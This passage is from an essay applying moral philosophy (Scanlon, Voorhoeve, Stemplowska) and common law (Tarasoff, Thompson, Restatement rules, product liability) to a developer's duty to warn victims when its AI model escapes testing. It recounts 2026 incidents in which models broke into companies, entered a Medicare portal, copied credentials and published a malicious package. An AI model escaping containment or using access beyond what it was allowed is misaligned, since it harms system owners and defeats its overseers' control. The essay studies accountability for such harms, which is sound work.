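One explanation is that the woman gave up her right to complain by choosing to take the risk. Scanlon calls this the Forfeiture View and rejects it. He imagines a man who hears the warning, forgets it and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. This man never decided to take a risk, yet Scanlon thinks he has no complaint either, because the officials gave him a good enough opportunity to avoid the harm.

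The value of an opportunity to act depends on the conditions in which people get it. Scanlon remarks in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) that ordering for himself is worth less if the menu is in Chinese, which he cannot read. Likewise, OpenAI's email to Services Australia was easy to mistake for a routine tip, so it gave the agency a poorer opportunity to act than a clearer message would have.

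Warnings do not replace other precautions. Scanlon lists them as safeguards alongside fences and guards, and he writes that after people have been warned, it remains an open question whether they have had enough protection. Officials who put up signs but left the trucks uncovered would not have done enough. A developer likewise could not justify running poorly contained tests by announcing that its agents might get into other people's computers. A business could avoid that danger by disconnecting from the internet, but this hardly makes the damage its own responsibility. Scanlon's *Health Care and Responsibility*, a handout for a 2019 lecture, makes a similar point about injuries that people could avoid by never walking near traffic.

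Other precautions do not replace warnings either. Suppose a developer isolated its test network properly, had outsiders check it and watched the model closely, but the model still escaped. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon considers a principle that lets people go ahead with risky projects if they take a certain level of care. Someone injured by such a project has a reason to reject the principle, while those who benefit have a reason to reject anything stricter. If the principle is sound, the careful developer wronged nobody by running the test. It still owes a warning, just as the driver must flag down the next car even if the ropes holding the timber were new and well tied. Earlier care affects how much anyone should blame the developer for the escape, but once the developer knows about the escape, it can take the further precaution of warning others, and it has no excuse for not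 doing so.

### The objection from the curious

The main criticism of Scanlon's account concerns the woman who climbed the fence. Scanlon says that nobody wants the opportunity to breathe dangerous chemicals, so a warning about them has value only because it makes injury less likely. But the warning made this woman's injury more likely, so it is hard to see how it could have improved her position.

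In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007), Voorhoeve changes the case so that the officials must choose between two campaigns. The first reaches everyone, but its plain wording will predictably tempt one resident, Curious, to visit the site. The second uses vivid pictures that would keep even Curious at home, but they cost more, so the campaign will miss another resident, Walker, who will be out on his daily walk. The officials do not know who either person will be, and the injury would be equally severe. Most people would choose the first campaign because Curious could avoid the harm and Walker could not. Voorhoeve shares that judgement but argues that Scanlon can't explain it.

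Scanlon originally answered that people in general have reason to want a warning, even if a particular person responds badly to it, and that officials can't be expected to study everyone's temperament. Voorhoeve replies that they don't need to, because they already know how a population tends to respond to each campaign, and governments use this knowledge when they put pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets.

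In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), Scanlon answers that the difficulty lies in how contractualism handles risk, and he accepts that contractualists should sometimes judge a risk by people's prospects beforehand. He compares warnings to vaccines, a comparison Stemplowska sets out in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis* (2021). A vaccine with a 95 per cent chance of working protects everyone who takes it, including those for whom it fails, as long as nobody can tell in advance who they are. If officials instead gave a perfect vaccine to 95 per cent of people at random and a placebo to the rest, they would have done nothing for those who got the placebo. On this analogy, Curious received an imperfect vaccine and Walker received a placebo.

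Stemplowska objects, first, that we can often tell in advance who will ignore a warning. Second, the warning caused Curious's visit, so a closer comparison would be a vaccine that prevents the disease but drives 5 per cent of people to suicide. Third, before anyone draws lots for the placebo, everybody has the same 95 per cent chance of protection as under the other scheme. Scanlon's answer to the third objection seems to depend on treating natural chance differently from chance that a policy introduces. Chau finds this distinction hard to grasp and notes that Scanlon himself calls the response controversial (*Commentary on "Responsibility for Health and the Value of Choice"*, 2024).

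Scanlon's reply seems good enough in the ordinary case, where a developer writes to many people and can't guess who will mishandle the message. It is weaker when the developer can guess. A teacher who runs an old chemistry wiki probably won't know what to do with a page of server logs, so a developer that sends nothing else can't reasonably say the teacher had a fair chance.

### Useless and harmful warnings

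Some people can't use a warning to protect themselves. Stemplowska imagines being in Pompeii the day before the eruption and being offered a horse that is bound to throw and kill its rider. The horse gives her another option but doesn't make her any safer. Similarly, if an agent has posted a patient's medical history online and strangers have saved copies, the patient can't make it private again. A warning would not reduce that harm, so the four-premise argument gives no reason to send one.

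There may be other reasons to tell the patient. Scanlon points out that people value making their own decisions partly because it marks them as competent adults, and a company that decides what patients are better off not knowing denies them that standing. This supports a duty of candour, which is different from a duty to warn. A developer should also be slow to conclude that someone can do nothing, because it knows little about that person's life. The patient might, for example, want to tell an employer or a sister before that person hears it elsewhere.

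The duty to warn also changes little if the danger later passes. Suppose the dental wholesaler's passwords stay on the file-sharing site for a month and nobody finds them. Philosophers call this a pure risk, and they disagree about whether such a risk is itself a harm. Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* gives the example of a woman who lives her whole life unaware of a heart condition that never troubles her. Larkfield, the developer in the password example, should have warned the wholesaler either way, because it had to decide before anyone knew whether the passwords would be found.

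A warning can also make things worse. In February 2010, hundreds of people stood on Sydney's beaches to watch for a tsunami despite widespread broadcasts warning of the danger, and some swam out to meet it. Stemplowska cites them as real-life counterparts of Curious, though some may not have heard the broadcasts. When a model escapes, the greater worry is that criminals will learn where to look from a public notice that names a site with an unrepaired flaw.

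The risk that a warning will help attackers is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weak reason for silence, since a private message to the site's owner carries much less of that risk. The problem is serious only when a developer cannot identify the people in danger and has to warn everyone. Even then, it can often leave out whatever an attacker would need. The risk of panic is also a weak reason for silence. If a clinic might shut down its whole booking system in alarm, the developer should explain which part is at risk. The developer should also distrust its own predictions of panic, because it benefits from staying silent.

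### Costs and small risks

Sending an email takes almost no effort, but finding out who should receive it may take a great deal. OpenAI had to search billions of runs. Scanlon accepts that there is a limit to how far people must go to protect others, and Stemplowska describes a country so short of resources in wartime that officials must move the waste without warning anyone. She thinks an injured resident would have no complaint. An AI company could cite a lack of resources to excuse an incomplete search of old records, but not to excuse failing to write to a victim it had already found.

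Warning others may also embarrass a developer or expose it to a lawsuit, but these harms should count for little. Nobody would excuse the poisoner for keeping quiet because she feared the police. A promise of secrecy to a business partner is harder to dismiss, since the partner may have done nothing wrong.

Warnings also take up recipients' time, which matters when thousands of people each face a tiny risk. Suppose 9,000 site owners each have an independent 1 in 9,000 chance of an intrusion that would cost $90,000. The chance that at least one owner has an intrusion is about 63 per cent, but each owner's expected loss is $10. Checking a site takes an hour, which the owner values at $40.

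Contractualists disagree about such cases. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* explains that those who take the ex ante view compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. On that view no owner has much to complain about, because each would spend $40 to avoid an expected loss of $10. The ex post view considers how people actually end up. On that view, somebody will probably lose $90,000 and have a far stronger complaint than anyone could make about a wasted hour. The ex ante view fits ordinary practice better here, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that it cannot explain why the eventual victim of a risky practice should receive compensation.

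The dispute matters less for warnings than it seems, because a warning does not force anyone to spend the hour. If the developer states the odds honestly, an owner can read the message in a minute and decide whether to check. An owner who stores medical records might check, while a hobbyist might sensibly do nothing. There must be a point, though nobody can put a precise number on it, below which even a short message isn't worthwhile, since people who receive many trivial alerts stop reading them.

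### A duty to warn or to protect

A developer's duty to warn is better understood as part of a duty to protect people from the danger it created. A developer that gets no answer to its warning should therefore try again by another route, because the danger has not changed. If the duty were only to warn, sending one clear message to the right address would fulfill it.

Voorhoeve gives another reason to think of the duty this way, which is that reducing a hazard can matter more than telling everyone about it. Suppose the officials could cover the excavation so that anyone exposed would only cough for a week. The cover would take part of the warning budget, so Walker would not hear about the danger and would get the cough. Voorhoeve thinks the officials should still choose the cover over a campaign that reaches everyone but leaves Curious with permanent lung damage.

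The duty to protect does not allow a developer to do whatever it thinks would help. Larkfield should not enter the wholesaler's network to change the passwords itself, because that would be a further intrusion and the wholesaler knows better which accounts its staff need that morning. Larkfield should immediately ask the file-sharing site to delete the exposed file and write to the wholesaler. The wholesaler still needs the warning because someone may already have copied the file, and only the wholesaler can safely change the passwords.

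## The duty to warn in common law

Courts have been reluctant to make anyone protect a stranger, although a moral duty to protect people from a danger one has created is fairly easy to defend. The law of negligence is part of the common law, which judges in countries such as the United States, England, Canada and Australia have built up case by case. According to Stapleton (2009), almost all lawyers across the common-law world agree that nobody has a legal duty to rescue a drowning stranger, even though most courts would accept that the failure to help was a cause of the death.

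The common law generally does not require people to warn or rescue strangers. Judges keep this rule mainly because they find it hard to say how much the law should demand of bystanders, especially when any of fifty people could have helped. But they have made exceptions. One covers people with a special relationship to the dangerous person or the victim, and another covers people whose own conduct created the danger. Either exception might require an AI developer to warn the owner of a computer its model has entered.

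Most of the leading cases on warning strangers are American, and many are Californian. Each American state has its own common law, so a Californian ruling does not bind courts in other states or countries. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the law in books called Restatements, which have no legal force until a court adopts them.

### The patient and the victim

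In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley. He told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help have Poddar committed to a mental hospital. Officers detained him, decided that he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of psychiatry then asked the police to return the psychologist's letter, told staff to destroy the therapy notes, and ordered them not to commit Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on October 27.

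Her parents alleged these facts when they sued, and a trial court dismissed the case without testing them. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that the parents could sue the therapists for failing to protect her. The court held that when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, calling the police or taking other steps. The court's first ruling, in 1974, had required a warning. The court reheard the case after psychiatrists objected, and replaced this requirement with the broader duty to protect.

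The court held that the therapists' relationship with their dangerous patient was enough to give them a duty to Tarasoff, although she was not their patient and they had not promised to look after her. It relied partly on older cases about infectious disease, in which doctors who had failed to diagnose a patient or warn the family were liable to people who caught the illness. It also cited a federal case in which the Veterans Administration had sent a mental patient to work on a farm without telling the farmer about his background. The farmer let him come and go, and the patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her. The agency was liable for her death although it had no special relationship with her.

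The therapists argued that nobody can reliably predict violence. One dissenting opinion cited a study of 989 patients whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. A court decision forced the authorities to move them to ordinary hospitals anyway, and in the following year only seven did or threatened anything serious enough to be sent back. The majority answered that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that some unnecessary warnings were acceptable for the sake of saving lives. It also held that a patient's confidentiality must give way as far as necessary to avert the danger.

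The campus police, however, had no duty to warn Tarasoff. They had detained Poddar and released him, but the court found that they had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff.

### Whom to warn, and on what information

Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the California Supreme Court refused to extend the duty to a whole neighbourhood. According to the complaint, the county had sent a juvenile offender, James F., to his mother's home on temporary leave, knowing he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood if released. Within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away.

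The majority held that the county did not have to warn anyone, because James had not indicated which child he meant. An agency that releases an offender may be liable only for failing to warn a "named or readily identifiable victim or group of victims who can be effectively warned". California had about 315,000 people on probation in 1977, and the judges thought that people would stop heeding warnings if they received one about every offender who had made a vague threat. They also doubted that parents who already locked their doors and told their children to beware of strangers would do much more if warned. The legislature had also chosen to run release programmes knowing that some offenders would commit new crimes.

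Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He argued that the county had a duty to take care even if it could not identify the victim, and that being able to identify the victim affected only what the county should have done. Even if warning every family was impractical, the county could have told James's mother, who might have kept him away from small children. Tobriner pointed out that doctors must warn patients when a medicine makes driving dangerous, which protects other road users whom the doctors could not identify.

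I think Tobriner had the better argument, but later courts mostly followed the majority. In *Vu v. Singer Company*, a federal appeals court described how California courts had extended the requirement of an identifiable victim to cases about controlling a dangerous person. The ABA Journal reported that Jaycee Dugard lost her suit against the federal government over its supervision of the parolee who kidnapped her. Two of the three appeal judges did not consider her a "specifically identifiable victim". The requirement is somewhat flexible, though. In *Hedlund v. Superior Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court allowed claims by a woman whom a patient had threatened and by her young son, even though the patient had not threatened him.

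A victim may be identifiable even if the dangerous person has threatened nobody in particular. In *Jablonski v. United States* (1983), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Californian law to a killing by a patient of a veterans' hospital. Phillip Jablonski had recently attacked the mother of Melinda Kimball, the woman he lived with. The police told the hospital's head of psychiatric services about Jablonski's criminal record, but the head of services did not tell the doctor who saw him. Nobody requested Jablonski's old medical records, which described repeated attempts to kill his former wife. Two doctors suggested to Kimball that she stay away from him. She moved out, but he killed her when she went back to his apartment.

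The court held that the records would have shown Kimball was in danger, and that the hospital was negligent in not getting them. It also agreed with the trial judge that the doctors' warnings were too vague to be adequate. Any one of the three failures, involving the police information, the records and the warnings, would have been enough to make the government liable.

In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), the California Court of Appeal held that a close relative's warning could trigger a therapist's duty to warn, just as a patient's own threat could. The therapist still had to believe that the patient posed a serious risk of grave bodily injury to someone. A father had told his son's therapist, Goldstein, that his son was suicidal and wanted to harm a man called Keith Ewing. As *Ethical Decision Making* recounts, the son entered a hospital voluntarily on June 21. Goldstein pleaded with the psychiatrist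 there to keep him, but the hospital discharged him, and on June 23 he killed Ewing and then himself. The trial court ruled for Goldstein, but the Court of Appeal disagreed.

Google's position in July 2026 was a little like Goldstein's. It learned from Irregular, the firm that had run its tests, that its models had broken into three companies. Under the reasoning in *Ewing*, it would not matter that Google had not discovered this itself.

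### Danger from one's own conduct

The other exception depends on the defendant's earlier conduct, so it requires no special relationship. Section 321 of the Second Restatement (1965) applies to someone who does an act and later "realizes or should realize" that it has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm to another person. That person must then take reasonable care to stop the risk from taking effect.

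Under section 39 of the Third Restatement's volumes on physical and emotional harm, a person whose earlier conduct created a "continuing risk of physical harm of a type characteristic of the conduct" must take reasonable care to "prevent or minimize the harm". This duty arises even if the earlier conduct was not a tort (a civil wrong).

Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor, gives several examples of a duty to warn that arises after a blameless act in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. In one, adapted from the First Restatement of 1934, a man lends his neighbour a car that he reasonably believes to be sound. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes were sluggish. He doesn't tell the neighbour, and the next day the brakes fail and the neighbour is hurt. The man did nothing wrong by lending the car, but he may be liable for keeping quiet afterwards. Engstrom also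 cites a 1978 Californian appeal decision for the rule that a doctor who fitted a contraceptive device before anyone knew it was dangerous must warn the patient once the danger becomes apparent.

The word "characteristic" keeps the rule from covering every later misfortune. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, Bill takes his friend Mike to a basketball game. Mike, distracted by his team's bad loss, falls down several rows of stairs on the way out. Mike would not have been there without Bill, but falling down stairs is not a characteristic risk of taking a friend to a game, so this rule does not oblige Bill to help him.

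Where the rule applies, a claimant must still prove that the defendant was careless. A driver whose car stalls on a busy road owes other drivers reasonable care, but staying in the car may be the safest choice.

Courts have widely accepted the rule but rarely use it. *The Paradox of Continuing Risk* (Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal, 2025) counts 31 American jurisdictions that have adopted it, meaning that at least one court there has applied it and none has rejected it. The paper also identifies many cases in which the rule would clearly have created a duty, but neither the lawyers nor the judges mentioned it. According to Engstrom's review of an earlier draft, courts cite the rule often only in Texas and West Virginia. Lawyers may not know about the rule, and judges who rarely see it argued have little chance to learn about it. Judges may also worry that it is too open-ended, since most negligence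 cases involve a defendant who created some risk.

California's position is uncertain. In *Tarasoff*, the California Supreme Court considered on its own initiative whether section 321 might apply to the police who had released Poddar. It saw no facts to support such a claim and left the question open, adding that the claim would raise difficult problems of causation and public policy. In *Thompson*, the same court described this as rejecting the rule. Neither passage stops a claimant from relying on section 321 against a defendant who did much more to create the danger, but a developer's lawyers would cite both.

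### Which rule suits an escaped model

*Tarasoff* is the obvious case to cite when a company knows that something dangerous has escaped and says nothing. Like the therapist in that case, the developer knows about a danger to someone with whom it has no relationship, and a claimant could argue that the developer's power over the model is a kind of special relationship.

The analogy is weak, mainly because the therapists did not create the person who posed the danger. Poddar was an adult who came to them with his own intentions, and the court had to explain why treating him made them responsible for what he might do to someone else. A developer's responsibility needs much less explanation, because the developer trained the model, chose its task and connected it to the internet.

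The therapists also owed Poddar confidentiality, and much of the argument in *Tarasoff* was about whether dangerous patients would stop seeking help if therapists could repeat what patients told them. A developer has not promised its model confidentiality. It may have promised confidentiality to the customer whose task the model was doing, but that promise protects the customer.

Harm is also easier for a developer to predict. The therapists had to judge whether a man would carry out a threat, but a developer that finds an escape in its logs knows that the model has already entered someone's system. The developer may still have to guess whether a criminal will use a leaked password.

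Cases about custody come closer. The California Supreme Court noted in *Tarasoff* that a mental hospital may be liable if it negligently allows a dangerous patient to escape. The same court discussed *Johnson v. State of California* (1968) in both *Tarasoff* and *Thompson*. In *Johnson*, the state had placed a youth with homicidal tendencies with a foster mother without telling her about them, and he attacked her. The court held that those who create a foreseeable danger must warn the people it threatens if those people could not readily discover it themselves. This holding is very close to the prior-conduct rule.

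English law also imposes no general duty to rescue but makes exceptions for custody. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from their officers on an island at night and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care. The case concerned careless supervision, so it does not settle whether the officers should have warned anyone. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, would have limited the duty to owners of property near the place of escape, and it is hard to see what "near" would mean for a model on the internet.

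The prior-conduct rule fits an escaped model better than any of these cases because a court could apply it without deciding what sort of thing a model is. If the court treated the model as something like a person, the developer might argue that the model had acted independently, but the developer would then look like a custodian with more control over the model than a therapist has over an outpatient. If the court treated the model as a tool, everything the model did would trace back to the developer's own conduct in running it. On either view, the developer would have difficulty presenting itself as a bystander.

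Larkfield, the imaginary developer whose model left a dental wholesaler's passwords on a public website, would have a duty under section 39 once the passwords were public, even if it had not been negligent in running the test. Similarly, the man who lent his neighbour a car reasonably believed that it was sound, but he had a duty once he heard about the brakes.

More than one party can have this duty. A firm that left a test network connected to the internet helped create the danger, and so did an operator that gave an agent more access than its task needed. Section 39 applies to anyone whose conduct created the risk, so the developer cannot escape the duty just by blaming its partner.

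The requirement of a characteristic risk should be easy to meet when a model escapes from a test of its hacking ability and breaks into a computer, because people isolate such tests to prevent that. It would be harder to meet if a technician tripped over a cable while rushing to disconnect a server. An agent doing ordinary office work falls between these cases. In early 2026 a developer might have argued that unauthorized access was not a characteristic risk of having an agent look up health statistics, but that argument is harder to make after the Medicare incident.

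### People the developer cannot name

A developer could cite *Thompson* to argue that it need not warn people it cannot identify, but this does not help once the model has entered a system, because the developer's logs usually contain an address, an account or a company name. Finding the owner from these may take some work. The California Supreme Court accepted in *Tarasoff* that it would sometimes be unreasonable to require a therapist to investigate who the victim was, but added that in other cases a moment's thought may be enough to identify them. OpenAI knew from its records that an agent had entered a Medicare portal, and the agency that runs Medicare is well known.

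The duty is harder to extend to people who merely share the same weakness. One Claude model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one, and a court that followed *Thompson* would probably not require Anthropic to warn all the others. It might require a warning to a smaller group with something specific in common, such as the customers of one hosting company whose passwords the model had copied. They would be a "readily identifiable" group, and the hosting company could contact all of them.

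Some of the reasons in *Thompson* also do not apply to software. Parents who hear that an unnamed offender has come home can do little beyond what they already do, whereas a site owner who learns that a particular key has leaked can replace it. California's legislature had decided that the public should bear some risk for the sake of rehabilitation, but no legislature has made a similar decision about tests of AI models.

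The prior-conduct rule does not seem to require an identifiable victim. It applies to the driver of a stalled car, who doesn't know who will come round the bend. A developer that can't name the people in danger may still have to take some other reasonable step, such as asking a registry to remove a malicious package. Tobriner had this kind of step in mind when he wrote about James's mother.

### Foreseeability

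Developers may also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. California courts start from the principle that everyone owes others ordinary care, and make exceptions only after weighing several considerations. These include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected with it, how blameworthy the defendant was, how heavy a burden the duty would impose and whether insurance is available. The California Supreme Court called foreseeability the most important of these.

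American states disagree about whether a duty of care should depend on foreseeability. The Third Restatement removes foreseeability from the question of duty and has the jury consider it when deciding whether the defendant was careless. Steenson (2023) reports that some states have followed this approach, while others have rejected it or carried on as before. Iowa was among the first to adopt it, in 2009, and its courts are now supposed to presume a duty of care unless there is an exceptional reason not to. But Smith (2021), in *A Dereliction of Duty?*, found that the Iowa Supreme Court had often failed to apply the presumption when a defendant argued for an exemption. Where judges apply the presumption, a developer should find it harder to get a claim dismissed before it reaches a jury.

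The argument from surprise is much weaker against a claim for failure to warn than against a claim about the escape. Once Larkfield knew that working passwords were on a public website, it could easily foresee that somebody would use them, even if it could not have foreseen that its model would visit a dental wholesaler. The court should judge what was foreseeable at the time Larkfield kept quiet, which was after the escape.

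The question is harder if the developer did not know about the escape but should have. Section 321 covers people who "should realize" that they have created a risk, and in *Jablonski* the hospital was liable partly because of records it had never requested. A victim of one of the 2026 incidents could argue that unread transcripts are much the same. But in *Jablonski* an expert testified that psychiatrists in the area would normally have obtained such records. Justice Mosk agreed with the result in *Tarasoff* only because the therapists had actually predicted the killing, and he asked what professional standards there could be for predicting violence. AI developers could similarly ask what standard determines how many of their transcripts they should read, and how soon. That standard will probably become stricter now that several developers have found intrusions when they looked.

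Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. A duty based only on actual knowledge would make this worse, since a company could avoid the duty by not investigating.

### Data and physical harm

The most serious obstacle is that sections 321 and 39 cover only physical harm. The Third Restatement defines this as physical impairment of the human body, of land and buildings, or of tangible belongings. That definition excludes the theft of a password, a stranger reading a private message, and the week an engineer spends cleaning up a server. If a criminal used the leaked passwords to empty the wholesaler's bank account, the wholesaler's loss would be purely economic, and section 39 would give it no claim.

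Most of the known harm in 2026 was of this kind. Models copied credentials, read private files, deleted records and filled websites with junk. If a model deleted a company's records, the company might argue that erasing data physically alters the disk. That argument would be much harder to make about copying, which leaves the original unchanged.

Some escapes would clearly meet the requirement of bodily harm. If a model changed the settings of a hospital's drug dispenser and the developer told nobody, a patient who received the wrong dose would have suffered bodily harm. So would a worker injured by a machine after a model tampered with its controls. The rule therefore covers the escapes that would worry most people the most, but it gives the owner of a hacked wiki no claim.

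Courts could widen the duty. Ramakrishnan proposes that developers should be liable in negligence for economic or emotional injury when a model's conduct is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into a company's network and taking its passwords would seem to qualify. The proposal usefully excludes trivial cases, such as an agent that ignores a website's request limit. But it is an argument about what courts should do, so a lawyer advising a hacked company today could not rely on it.

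Older statements of the duty of care are broader. In *Tarasoff*, the California Supreme Court quoted the 1883 English judgment *Heaven v. Pender*, which described a duty to avoid injuring another's "person or property". A claimant could argue that data is property. That argument would still not cover many losses, and courts in England and the United States are generally unwilling to compensate claimants for economic loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to their property.

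### When the danger has passed

Section 39 also requires the risk to be continuing. Shutting down the model does not necessarily end the risk, because leaked passwords work until someone changes them and a malicious package can keep running on the machines that installed it. RubyGems did not know which keys OpenAI's agents might have taken, so it could not be sure the danger was over even after it removed their packages.

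The Medicare portal is a less clear case. While OpenAI investigated, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it, so the risk continued. But the flaw was there before the agent arrived, so the prior-conduct rule would probably not have required OpenAI to warn anyone. The rule would have applied if the agent had installed a way back in or published instructions for using the flaw.

The rule no longer requires a warning once the danger has ended. By the time OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were responsible for the intrusion, Hugging Face had shut them out and replaced some of the stolen credentials. At that stage, OpenAI's duty to warn would have covered only whatever could still be misused.

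A developer may also breach its duty while a danger lasts, yet cause no harm. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) discusses Buckley, a worker whose employer admitted negligently exposing him to asbestos. He had no symptoms, so he could not recover damages in negligence, and he could not have obtained a court order to stop the exposure while it was happening. Adar and Perry want to abolish the requirement of harm, so that people could sue over the creation of foreseeable and unreasonable risks. They call this thinking the unthinkable, and courts have not accepted it. If the wholesaler's passwords sat on a public website for a month and nobody used them, the wholesaler could not sue Larkfield in negligence, even if Larkfield had known the whole time that they were there.

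## Liability for failing to warn

Suppose instead that a criminal had used the passwords to empty the wholesaler's account. Even if the court recognised a duty to warn and allowed compensation for purely economic loss, the wholesaler would have to prove that Larkfield knew or should have known the passwords were public, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a timely warning would have prevented the theft.

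Larkfield's logs and internal messages would show what it knew. If nobody at Larkfield had read the logs, the wholesaler could argue that Larkfield had constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats a party as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed.

Whether a developer warned adequately is harder to judge if it sent an incomplete warning than if it sent none. According to a review in Jotwell, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted the American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability, want claimants to describe a "reasonable alternative warning" that the defendant could have given. A victim who received no warning could propose almost any clear message. Services Australia would have to be more specific, because OpenAI emailed it about the Medicare portal. The agency might argue that OpenAI should have reported an intrusion rather than a "security vulnerability",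 and should also have telephoned.

### Whether a warning would have helped

A claim for failure to warn covers only the harm that happened after a warning could have arrived. Ramakrishnan explains the general rule that the careless aspect of the defendant's conduct must have caused the injury. Here the careless aspect is the silence, so a court would set aside any harm the model did earlier.

Failing to warn would create very little liability in the case of the malicious package that a Claude model published. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic found the incident in July, when the package was no longer available, so a warning could not have prevented any downloads. The security company that lost credentials could claim only for misuse of them between the day Anthropic should have warned it and the day it did.

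The company could argue that Anthropic should have known sooner, but this would not help its claim over the downloads either. Even an engineer watching the run live would have had only an hour to notice the package, understand what it did and reach the registry's staff. A warning the next day might still have helped the owners of the 15 systems, who could have cleaned their machines and replaced their credentials.

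The Medicare portal had no such time limit. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12 but did not email Services Australia until September 10. Nobody is known to have used the flaw in the meantime, but suppose a criminal had used it to copy non-public files on August 25. The agency took five days to confirm the flaw after OpenAI's email. At that pace, an email on August 13 would have led to confirmation on August 18, a week before the theft. If the theft had happened on August 15, OpenAI could plausibly reply that the agency would not have acted in time.

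So causation would be fairly easy to prove for the portal and very hard for the package. A duty to warn would be easier to prove for the package, because Anthropic's model created the danger there, whereas the flaw in the portal existed before OpenAI's agent arrived.

It is also hard for claimants to prove what they would have done with a warning they never received. Courts have responded with a "heeding presumption", which lets claimants reach the jury on fairly weak evidence that they would have followed the warning. Ramakrishnan gives other examples of courts relaxing the rules on causation when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a crew member fell overboard, and the ship's captain decided not to search because nobody had seen him for more than five hours. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court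 made the defendant pay full damages.

A court that followed *Gardner* might be equally impatient with a developer that knew of a victim and did nothing. But the heeding presumption concerns only what the recipient of a warning would have done. It doesn't establish that there was enough time for a warning to help, so it would help Services Australia far more than the people who downloaded the package within that hour.

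### Warnings about products

Product liability is the branch of law that deals with harm from defective products, and an inadequate warning counts as one kind of defect. Manufacturers sometimes discover a danger only after the product is in use. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement on product liability, published in 1998, a seller must then warn people if a reasonable person in its position would do so. The duty applies even if the product was not defective when the seller sold it. There are four conditions:

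1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
2. The seller can identify those who need a warning and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. The seller can get a warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Many American states recognise a duty to warn about products after they are sold, according to *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016), an article by the law firm Wilson Elser.

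The Iowa Supreme Court adopted the four conditions in 1999, in a case about cultivators, which are machines for working soil. The manufacturer, Wil-Rich, knew of earlier accidents, and from 1987 it knew that a competitor, Deere & Company, was running a programme to warn its own customers. Wil-Rich didn't start a programme until 1994, mainly because it had difficulty tracing the owners of machines it had already sold. According to the opinion, published by Justia, the jury awarded $2,057,000, including $500,000 in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. Lexplug's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* explains that, on appeal, the court held that the jury had needed more guidance than a general instruction about reasonableness.

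A developer whose model has escaped is usually better placed to warn victims than Wil-Rich was, because its logs may contain the address of every system the model entered and it can write to the owners the same day. If section 10 applied, most developers would struggle to argue that they could not identify the victims or that a warning was too burdensome.

But section 10 probably does not apply to most of the escapes of 2026, because they happened while developers were testing or training their models. Product liability covers only products that someone sells or otherwise distributes, and Ramakrishnan concludes that it does not cover models that developers run internally. Even if customers could buy access to the same model, nobody had bought the copy that escaped from the test. Ramakrishnan adds that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product, although a federal trial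 court in Florida treated a chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

Courts could interpret distribution to include internal use, but Ramakrishnan warns of side effects. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects. If giving a model away for no commercial reason counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built a free application on it might be liable for the model's defects too.

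Being a bystander is less of an obstacle to suing. The Restatement makes sellers liable for "harm to persons or property" without limiting this to buyers, and American courts generally let bystanders sue, for example when a car's defective brakes injure a pedestrian. So if a commercially sold AI agent damaged a stranger's server, the stranger could in principle rely on product liability. Ramakrishnan is concerned that some product liability tests focus on what consumers expect from a product, when the people at risk from an AI agent may never have been its customers.

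*Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, offers state legislatures a model bill that would designate frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Such a law would settle whether these models count as products even though they are software, but it would not by itself make an internal test a sale.

Treating an AI model as a product might also make less difference to failure-to-warn claims than the word "product" suggests. Some product liability is strict, meaning the defendant pays even if it was careful. But the Iowa Supreme Court decided that strict and negligent failure to warn are functionally identical, because both depend on whether the manufacturer acted reasonably. Lexplug's *Olson v. Prosoco, Inc* reports that the court called the difference "illusory".

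### How much care is reasonable

Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known American test of reasonable care in 1947. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Hand had reasoned similarly in 1932, in a case that *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. A tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most other tugboats had none either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. OpenAI's point that its industry had no standard for reporting misbehaviour would therefore be a weak defence.

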